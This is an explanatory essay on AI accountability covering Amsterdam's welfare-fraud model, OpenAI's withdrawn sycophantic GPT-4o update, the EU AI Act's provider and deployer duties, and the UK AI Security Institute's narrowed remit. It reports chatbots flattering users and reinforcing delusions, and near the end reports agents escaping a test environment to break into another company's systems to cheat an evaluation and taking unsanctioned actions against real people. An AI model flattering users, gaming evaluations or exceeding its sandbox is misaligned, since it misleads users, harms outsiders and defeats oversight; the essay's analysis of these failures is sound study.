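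Officials also had little basis for guessing what recipients would accept. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for it ever to agree. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than other people. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The city council has since revoked the ordinance behind the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), so Amsterdam has lost one means of asking recipients.

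Rejecting an algorithm does not make enforcement fair. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Amsterdam could have looked for bias among its caseworkers without building a model, since that requires only their decisions and a second check of each case. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

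## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Unlike the applicants in Amsterdam, who could not change the model that scored them, ChatGPT's users can influence the model they use, because OpenAI trains later versions partly on their ratings of its answers. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version agreed with people too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look better without being better.

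OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What changed in training

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

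The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose that training scores an answer as

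R = (1 − w) × Q + w × A,

where Q is its quality according to the older signals, A is the share of users who would approve of it, and w is the weight on approval. Someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6, while a flattering one has 0.5 and 0.9 (all these figures are invented). The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. If w starts at 0.2 and each of two changes adds 0.2, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead. Both together raise w to 0.6, and training then favours flattery.

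### The tests the update passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

The company then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. The company looked at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. They seemed to like it.

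Experienced staff also talk to each model before release, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No pre-release test measured it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore released an update that did not meet its Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

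OpenAI had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against a few testers' unease. It released the update because users liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The update passed both the technical checks and an A/B test, which is a kind of field test with real users. But the A/B test used approval as a proxy for benefit to the user, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win approval. Adding participants would not have corrected this problem, though asking users later whether they regretted acting on the model's advice might have.

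The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people had acted on a sycophantic answer.

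### How approval feeds back into the model

The episode fits a loop with four steps:

1. Users give better ratings to answers that agree with them.
2. The developer uses those ratings as a training signal.
3. Training makes the model agree more often.
4. Users trust the model more and return to it, which produces more ratings.

In the chatbot example from DeepMind's evaluation layers, users changed their habits when the model improved. Here, users' reactions also change the model. Their ratings do not alter a released model immediately, but they help shape the next version, and OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Evaluators can therefore test a version accurately before release and still learn little about the one people will be using a few months later. Memory can also change how the model behaves with a particular user between updates. OpenAI had seen cases where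 memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The evidence for the four steps is uneven. OpenAI confirmed the second. For the third, it said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but did not report an experiment repeating the training without the new signal. The first and fourth depend on how people react to agreement, which researchers have tested directly. The April update shows at most one pass through the loop, because OpenAI interrupted it.

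### Experiments with sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a quarrel and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature.

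These percentages depend partly on the researchers' choices. They selected Reddit posts for which the human rate of agreement was zero, so any mistake in the writer's favour counts as sycophancy. For the harmful acts, they left out answers that took no explicit side, so the typical model's figure is based on 1,432 answers to 6,560 statements. The researchers also counted the omitted answers in other ways and report that models still endorsed actions far more than people did.

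They then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

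| | Imagined quarrel, with tone varied | Imagined quarrel, with stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

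In the live chat, participants' average belief that they were right rose from about 4.2 to 5.2, and their willingness to make amends fell by about a tenth. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Telling people that the reply came from a human made no significant difference either, so labelling answers as AI-generated is unlikely to protect people.

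The last two rows of the table support the first and fourth steps of the loop. Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise, and they expected to come back. But they stated these intentions minutes after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether they later returned or made up with the other person.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. The experiments had no neutral group, partly because participants often read neutral replies as agreement.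 In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so a participant who felt more justified was not necessarily mistaken.

The supportive replies in the first experiment came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o that had not been instructed to flatter. Sycophancy therefore predates the April update, and restoring an older version probably reduced it without removing it.

### Four weeks of daily use

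Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had released a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a month before the update. Seven of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four at OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

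The differences between the randomised groups were small. With time spent held constant, people who used the engaging voice ended up 0.03 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot on a five-point scale. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent. Holding time constant excludes any harm that comes from talking longer, and people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users.

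Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT changed the average person's loneliness. It did not vary sycophancy either, so it is only weak evidence for the idea of growing reliance.

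Newer research on teenagers is more alarming but no better at separating cause from effect. The Florida Attorney General cites a 2026 study from Drexel University that found all six components of behavioural addiction in teenagers' online posts about chatbots. Teenagers who post about using chatbots too much are not typical users, so the study shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

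### What the states allege

The Florida Attorney General cited that study in a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. It was the first lawsuit by a US state against the company. The complaint makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and defective design (PPC Land, 2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic to keep people talking "regardless of truth or safety", because longer conversations bring in training data and paid subscriptions.

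One of the complaint's examples is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. According to the complaint, ChatGPT spent weeks convincing him that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography, and told him he needed a paid subscription to develop it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures come from one conversation that went badly wrong, so they don't show how often ChatGPT agreed with or flattered other users. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

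Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits therefore should not count as eight independent investigations. California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

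These are all allegations. OpenAI told the eight states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents in the complaints may all predate it. The states reply that the current product may be no safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

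Florida and OpenAI disagree about whether the sycophancy was intentional. OpenAI says it was an unintended result of training, and the quick withdrawal of the update supports that. Yet a company can benefit from milder sycophancy without having planned it, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove a trait that users prefer. Internal documents might help settle the question of intent, and the New York attorney general has demanded records about sycophancy in a subpoena dated June 12, according to theinnovationattorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

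### What developers now check

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks. It also promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training. That may help with advice that people come to regret, but someone who has grown dependent on a flattering chatbot could remain satisfied for years.

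Anthropic's definition of a safety evaluation would also cover flattering answers that make harm more likely, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted that the way a model speaks to users can be a safety issue.

### Whether one more test closes the gap

A defender of the usual order can argue, with good reason, that OpenAI lacked one test and has now added it. Researchers had been publishing tests for sycophancy since at least 2023, the Model Spec already discouraged it, and staff recognised the fault after one weekend of use. A tester who described a terrible plan to the old and new models a hundred times, and counted how often each praised it, would probably have noticed the change without studying any users.

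The reply is less convincing for the subtler behaviour that Cheng and colleagues measured. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would accept a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you," a test of that kind could score the answer as independent because it contradicts the user, even though it flatters them.

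Writing a better test requires information that does not come from examining the model. The tester has to know what people ask. OpenAI conceded that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier. The tester also needs a standard for a good answer when no fact settles the question. Cheng and colleagues took theirs from Reddit voters and professional advice columnists, and acknowledge that it probably reflects American norms. Finally, the tester has to decide how much agreement is too much, which depends on how agreement affects people.

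Much of this knowledge was available before April 2025, though. The Reddit posts came from people describing their lives to one another, and many advice columnists could have explained why a person in a quarrel should hear the other side. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process. Writing the test required knowing how users talked and what bad advice does, which people could have learned from earlier versions of ChatGPT or without any chatbot. The social research had to come before this technical test, but it did not require releasing the faulty model.

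Testers would also need to revise the test regularly. The writer was at fault in all 2,000 Reddit posts, so a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. Testers would need to add quarrels in which the writer was right. If developers then train a model to do well on the test, it may learn to add a token criticism before agreeing as usual. People also keep finding new uses for chatbots, so before each major update testers would have to collect new examples of what users ask.

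## The EU AI Act's separate duties for providers and deployers

OpenAI decided for itself which tests the April 2025 update had to pass and which effects on users to look for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, divides such decisions between the "provider", which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. The Act is binding, unlike NIST's voluntary methods, but its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

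Suppose a company sells software that scores benefit claims for a city and puts the most doubtful ones at the top of the caseworkers' list. The Act classes tools as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. The company could argue that its ranking only prepares a human decision. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never one that profiles people. Michigan's MiDAS might have fallen outside the Act altogether, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

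### What the company does before the sale

Under Article 9, the company must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It should remove or reduce these risks through design where it can, add controls for those that remain, and give the city information and, where appropriate, training. Before the sale, it must test the software against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. For example, it might set a threshold that at least 60% of the claims at the top of the list contain an error. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and for a benefits tool the company makes that judgement.

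Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It sets no numerical threshold, but the provider must state in the instructions for use what accuracy it measured and which metric it used.

The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets makers of benefits tools do this themselves, even if there are no harmonised standards or equivalent specifications to follow, although the Commission has the power to change this. Without such standards or specifications, a company selling face recognition has to bring in a "notified body", an outside organisation authorised to certify products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the software keeps learning after the sale, changes that the company planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

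### What the city does before first use

Article 27 requires the city to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts using the software. The city must describe where the ranking fits into its handling of claims, how long and how often it will use the software, and which groups of people the software is likely to affect. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how staff will oversee the software, and say what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

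| Duty | Who | When | Main information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Company | Throughout the system's life, with tests before sale | Its own tests, expected uses and later monitoring |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Company | Before sale and throughout the system's life | Its own tests |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Company, without an outside certifier | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Its technical documents and quality controls |
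| Rights assessment (Article 27) | City | Before first use, with updates if something changes | The company's instructions and the city's knowledge of its own claimants |

The company may not sell a tool that fails the conformity assessment. The rights assessment is weaker because, although the city must finish it before first using the software, Article 27 sets no level of harm that would prohibit that use and does not require the regulator's approval.

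Many deployers do not have to do a rights assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants with AI is normally exempt, even though the Act classes such software as high-risk. Operators of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity are normally exempt too. The duty also does not cover AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, so a public hospital would not need a rights assessment for a lung-nodule detector that it buys as a medical device. If the authorities allow a system into use early for exceptional reasons, the deployer may be excused from notifying them of the assessment's results.

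According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a public authority such as the city must also register itself, the system and its purpose in an EU database. If a decision seriously affects someone, the deployer must explain on request what part the AI played in it.

A city can also decide not to use the software, even if the company has met all its duties. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that providers have the same duties throughout the EU so that products can move freely, whereas Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers. On this reading, public authorities may assess a system more thoroughly than the article requires or refuse to deploy it, and the provider cannot use EU law to challenge them.

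### Where the division leaks

The company and the city share responsibility for rights under the Act. Article 9 already requires the company to consider risks to rights, but only those that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. The company therefore has to act if the software tends to rank correct claims from single parents as doubtful, while the city has to act if it suspends payments during checks and has a six-week backlog. Both have duties when caseworkers treat a high rank as proof of fraud, because the company can change what the screen displays and the city can change how it trains and supervises staff. To foresee that problem, the company has to know how caseworkers work before it finishes the design. The order of the duties in the Act therefore does not support the precondition claim.

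The city in turn depends on what the company tells it. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover foreseeable risks to rights, but performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". An overall figure can mislead the city even if it is correct. Let *s* be a group's share of the people with correct claims, and *r* the share of them whom the software wrongly ranks as doubtful. With two groups, the overall rate is

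F = s<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> × r<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose the company tests its software on a population in which the first group makes up 90% and has a rate of 8%, and the second makes up 10% and has a rate of 28% (all these figures are invented). It correctly declares an overall rate of 10%. In a city where the second group makes up 40%, the rate would be 16%. The city cannot work this out from the declared 10%, and would need the rate for each group.

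The city could measure those rates on its own past claims, and a recent amendment to the Act makes this easier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act previously allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so it does not require the city to use the data this way.

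Article 27 also lets a deployer, in similar cases, rely on an earlier rights assessment or on one that the provider has already carried out. This saves a small town some work, but the town could end up just copying the provider's standard assessment, which cannot take account of the town's backlog or how its complaints office treats people.

The company also needs information from the city. The city sends its rights assessment to the regulator, but Article 27 does not require it to send the company a copy. The Act does require deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, and the provider must use this data to look for new risks. But if claimants abandon valid claims because they find the checks intimidating, the software's logs might show only that fewer people applied. The city might never report the problem if it did not consider it a fault in the software.

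Article 15, the most technical of the four, contains an example of entanglement. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider has to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A tool that ranks benefits claims for checking could easily create one. When caseworkers check the claims at the top of the list and find errors, the software learns to treat similar claims as suspicious, while errors further down go unrecorded. The company cannot prevent this without knowing which claims the city checks. The city could reduce the problem by checking some claims at random, but the company can only recommend that.

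A city that built its own model, as Amsterdam did, would be both provider and deployer. Its caseworkers could then easily pass findings to its engineers, but nobody outside the city would have to examine the model before use.

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that the Act concentrates on the properties of AI models and neglects the institutions that use them. In Terren's view, the Act does not systematically check whether a deployer has the capacity and incentives to use a system responsibly, and it treats a multinational with its own legal team the same as a small recruitment platform with little capacity for oversight. Terren does not discuss Article 27, which partly answers the criticism by requiring some deployers to plan for oversight and complaints. The criticism is stronger for recruitment, because private employers are normally exempt from that article.

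### Whether technical standards can settle questions about rights

The Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", which leave companies unsure what to do, and relies on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow them, but the law presumes that a system conforming to a standard published in the EU's Official Journal meets the requirements that the standard covers. The tests that a standards committee chooses can therefore be almost as binding as law.

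The case for leaving this work to standards bodies is that engineers cannot test a system against the word "appropriate." Without a shared method, each company would invent its own, regulators could not compare the results, and small companies would need expensive legal advice. A standard can also help protect rights without defining them. It could require companies to report errors for each group, use a large enough sample, and explain their choice of metric. The Act calls for balanced representation of interests in setting standards. The presumption covers only the Act's own requirements, so a claimant could still sue the city for discrimination even if the software met every standard.

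Critics reply that compliance with rights cannot be measured like a cable's strength, because whether unequal treatment is unlawful often depends on its purpose, whether a milder measure would do, and the person's circumstances, which courts weigh case by case. A committee that allowed error rates to differ by up to 20% between groups would be making a political decision. A numerical limit can also mislead, as the 80% rule in American hiring audits does. In addition, companies can pay staff to attend years of committee meetings more easily than charities can.

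Terren mentions hiring tools that met technical standards but still discriminated, including one that marked candidates down for having attended women's colleges. A better standard that required a comparison between men and women could have exposed the fault, so this is weaker evidence against standards than it seems.

Amsterdam's four measures of bias are a harder case because they gave conflicting results about which group the model treated worse. A standard could usefully require a company to calculate all four, but no calculation shows which of them ought to be equal across groups. If the committee writing the standard picks one, it decides what fairness means for every city that buys a conforming product. Otherwise the company decides, and for a benefits tool no outside certifier checks its choice. The critics are right that neither is well placed to decide. A city's elected council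 would be better placed, but the rights assessment comes after the company has built the model. The council would have to choose earlier, for example by writing its measure of fairness into the contract.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this, and the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The decision would then move to officials who answer to elected governments and the European Parliament, though they would face the same four measures.

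Few harmonised standards exist so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the delays. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, so it is unlikely to settle how much bias is acceptable.

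### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 9, 13, 15 and 27 applies yet. They were due to start for benefits tools on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The Omnibus cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than lawmakers expected. It did not list Article 43 among the postponed provisions, but there is little for a conformity assessment to check until the requirements apply.

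The Act gives existing systems more time to comply. If a company puts its benefits tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other cities, and both the company and the cities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. A bank's credit-scoring system released before December 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, as long as nobody changes its design significantly. This gives companies a reason to release early and leave the design alone, even though the law is meant to make them keep correcting faults.

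Other parts of the Act already apply. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. One bans some kinds of social scoring and could apply to a tool that penalised claimants for unrelated behaviour. New bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, began on December 2, 2026. In the meantime, data protection and equality law apply to benefits tools.

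The Omnibus made smaller changes to the rights assessment. Cities that have already assessed the risks to personal data, as EU data protection law often requires, may now refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts. Equality bodies and similar authorities can request documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. That could help an equality body investigate a complaint even if the claimant has no access to the documents.

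Lawyers and rights bodies disagree about the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because their main effect was to give the EU more time. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) had urged governments, providers and deployers to start preparing even if the dates changed. Both positions are reasonable, since postponement does not simplify the duties and a city can assess its software now without waiting for the law.

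### How organisations are preparing for rights assessments

The Act requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire for deployers to complete for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission invited comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the questionnaire and guidance on how to do the assessment.

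Others have produced their own tools. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the elements of a model template, and Mantelero later wrote a method note for EU-funded researchers. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* describes a five-phase process for public authorities. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and rights assessments in 64 pages. In October 2026, Catalonia's data protection authority released free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

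Such ratings make it easier to compare systems and to see whether a remedy has helped. They also raise the problem of construct validity again, because an official can score a claimant's right to social assistance without ever having met her. The choice of rights matters too. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights that the Act identifies, and they examine how well the assessment protects people who are vulnerable in several ways at once. A form that rates each right separately could miss the migrant women whom Amsterdam's adviser worried about.

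There is little evidence of how Article 27 assessments work in practice, because nobody has yet had to complete one. For its 2025 study, the Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to its press release. Interviews can show how organisations approach rights risks before the law requires them to, but not whether an assessment prevents harm to the people a system affects.

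Amsterdam's human rights assessment, a rough preview of the kind Article 27 requires, did not stop the city from piloting the model against the advice of benefit recipients' representatives. Article 27 would not have changed that, because it does not mention consultation. According to the law firm Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI*, public-sector deployers are only encouraged to involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups, so a city could complete the assessment without speaking to any claimants.

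## The UK AI Security Institute's narrowed remit

A government research institute has to choose which harms to devote its money and staff to. The UK opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. His decision concerned priority for resources, the fourth meaning of "technical safety first".

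### What the government kept and dropped

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) announced that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The government therefore kept some social harms, mainly crimes, in the remit and dropped others.

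Kyle (2025), in the written statement to Parliament *AI Security Institute*, described the remaining priorities as those the team had "always focussed on", which is only partly right. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 government document in which the institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". But the institute's first technical blog post, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and safeguards, according to its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*. On the public record, the government therefore gave up a stated aim more than an active programme.

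In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. The government broke up that department in July 2026. It moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, but *Machinery of Government changes* (UK government, 2026) did not specify who would take over the fairness work.

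Meanwhile, the institute's social research grew. Its *Our Research Agenda* (2025), published three months after the renaming, covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The work on societal resilience began that year and includes interviews and field observations of how organisations use AI. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the societal resilience team's first priorities as overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The institute has also published work on sycophancy, on whether chatbots misinform voters, and on workers' productivity.

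Most of the institute's published work is still technical. Between the renaming and late October 2026, it labelled 12 posts "Red Team" and four "Human Influence". Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million for 60 projects by February 2026. By contrast, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting social systems and infrastructure, or at most £4 million in total. These figures are rough indications, because the institute keeps some of its work secret and the Alignment Project's total includes money from partners.

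### The case for concentrating on severe risks

The institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is best placed to address. Severity matters, but it cannot settle a budget alone. If a harm has probability *p* and severity *s*, and another £1 million of research would reduce the expected harm by a fraction *r*, then the money prevents harm worth

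p × s × r.

Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 1% chance of happening and would do £50 billion of damage, while biased benefit decisions are certain to cost claimants £100 million (all figures are invented). If £1 million of research could reduce either the expected damage from attacks by 0.5% or claimants' losses by 4%, it would prevent £2.5 million of damage or £4 million of losses. If it could reduce the expected damage from attacks by 1% instead, it would prevent £5 million, and research on attacks would be the better use of the money. The choice depends heavily on *r*, the proportion of the harm that the research prevents, which nobody can estimate well for either kind of research.

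Scarce expertise is a better argument for specialising. The institute has access to unreleased models and works with the security services. A university can audit a hiring tool, but it would struggle to get the classified information needed to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon. Specialists are also expensive. The institute's June 2026 job advertisement for its Societal Impacts team, *Research Engineer*, offers £65,000 to £145,000 a year. This argument justifies a narrow remit for one institute as long as another body studies the harms it leaves out, including unfairness.

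Security questions can also be easier to test. A model either breaks into a simulated network or fails to, whereas Amsterdam's four measures of bias gave conflicting results about which group its model treated worse. Kyle had a point when he said that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", since engineers have no mandate to decide that for the country. But they could measure bias and leave that decision to Parliament, just as they can measure a model's hacking skills without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

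The societal resilience team concentrates on harms that it believes it can "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against". Choosing testable questions is sensible for a small team, but if every funder did the same, nobody would develop ways to track the other harms.

### Whose harms a technical agenda counts

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, criticised the direction of the field before the institute opened. The UK had just put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, while AI companies were investing in safety research and cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, they warned that, without checks, people use advanced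 digital technologies to gain money and power, harming democracy, justice and human rights. People could use a model this way even if it had passed every security test.

The renaming drew similar objections. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, technology experts worried that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the closer ties with defence, because advanced models have security weaknesses that could endanger the country.

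In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) explain how a technical agenda can determine whose harms count without anyone openly making that choice. People treat risk as an objective property of a model, even though someone has chosen which risks to name, measure and address. If the risk seems to lie in the model, responsibility falls to the company that built it and the experts who test it, and questions about rights and compensation come later or not at all.

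One example is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Headlines described a "rogue" agent. Independent investigators excluded governance from their scope, yet described several human design decisions that had contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was using the internet. That year, agents in a routine cyber evaluation at the AI Security Institute also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Technical tests can therefore affect outsiders who never agreed to take part.

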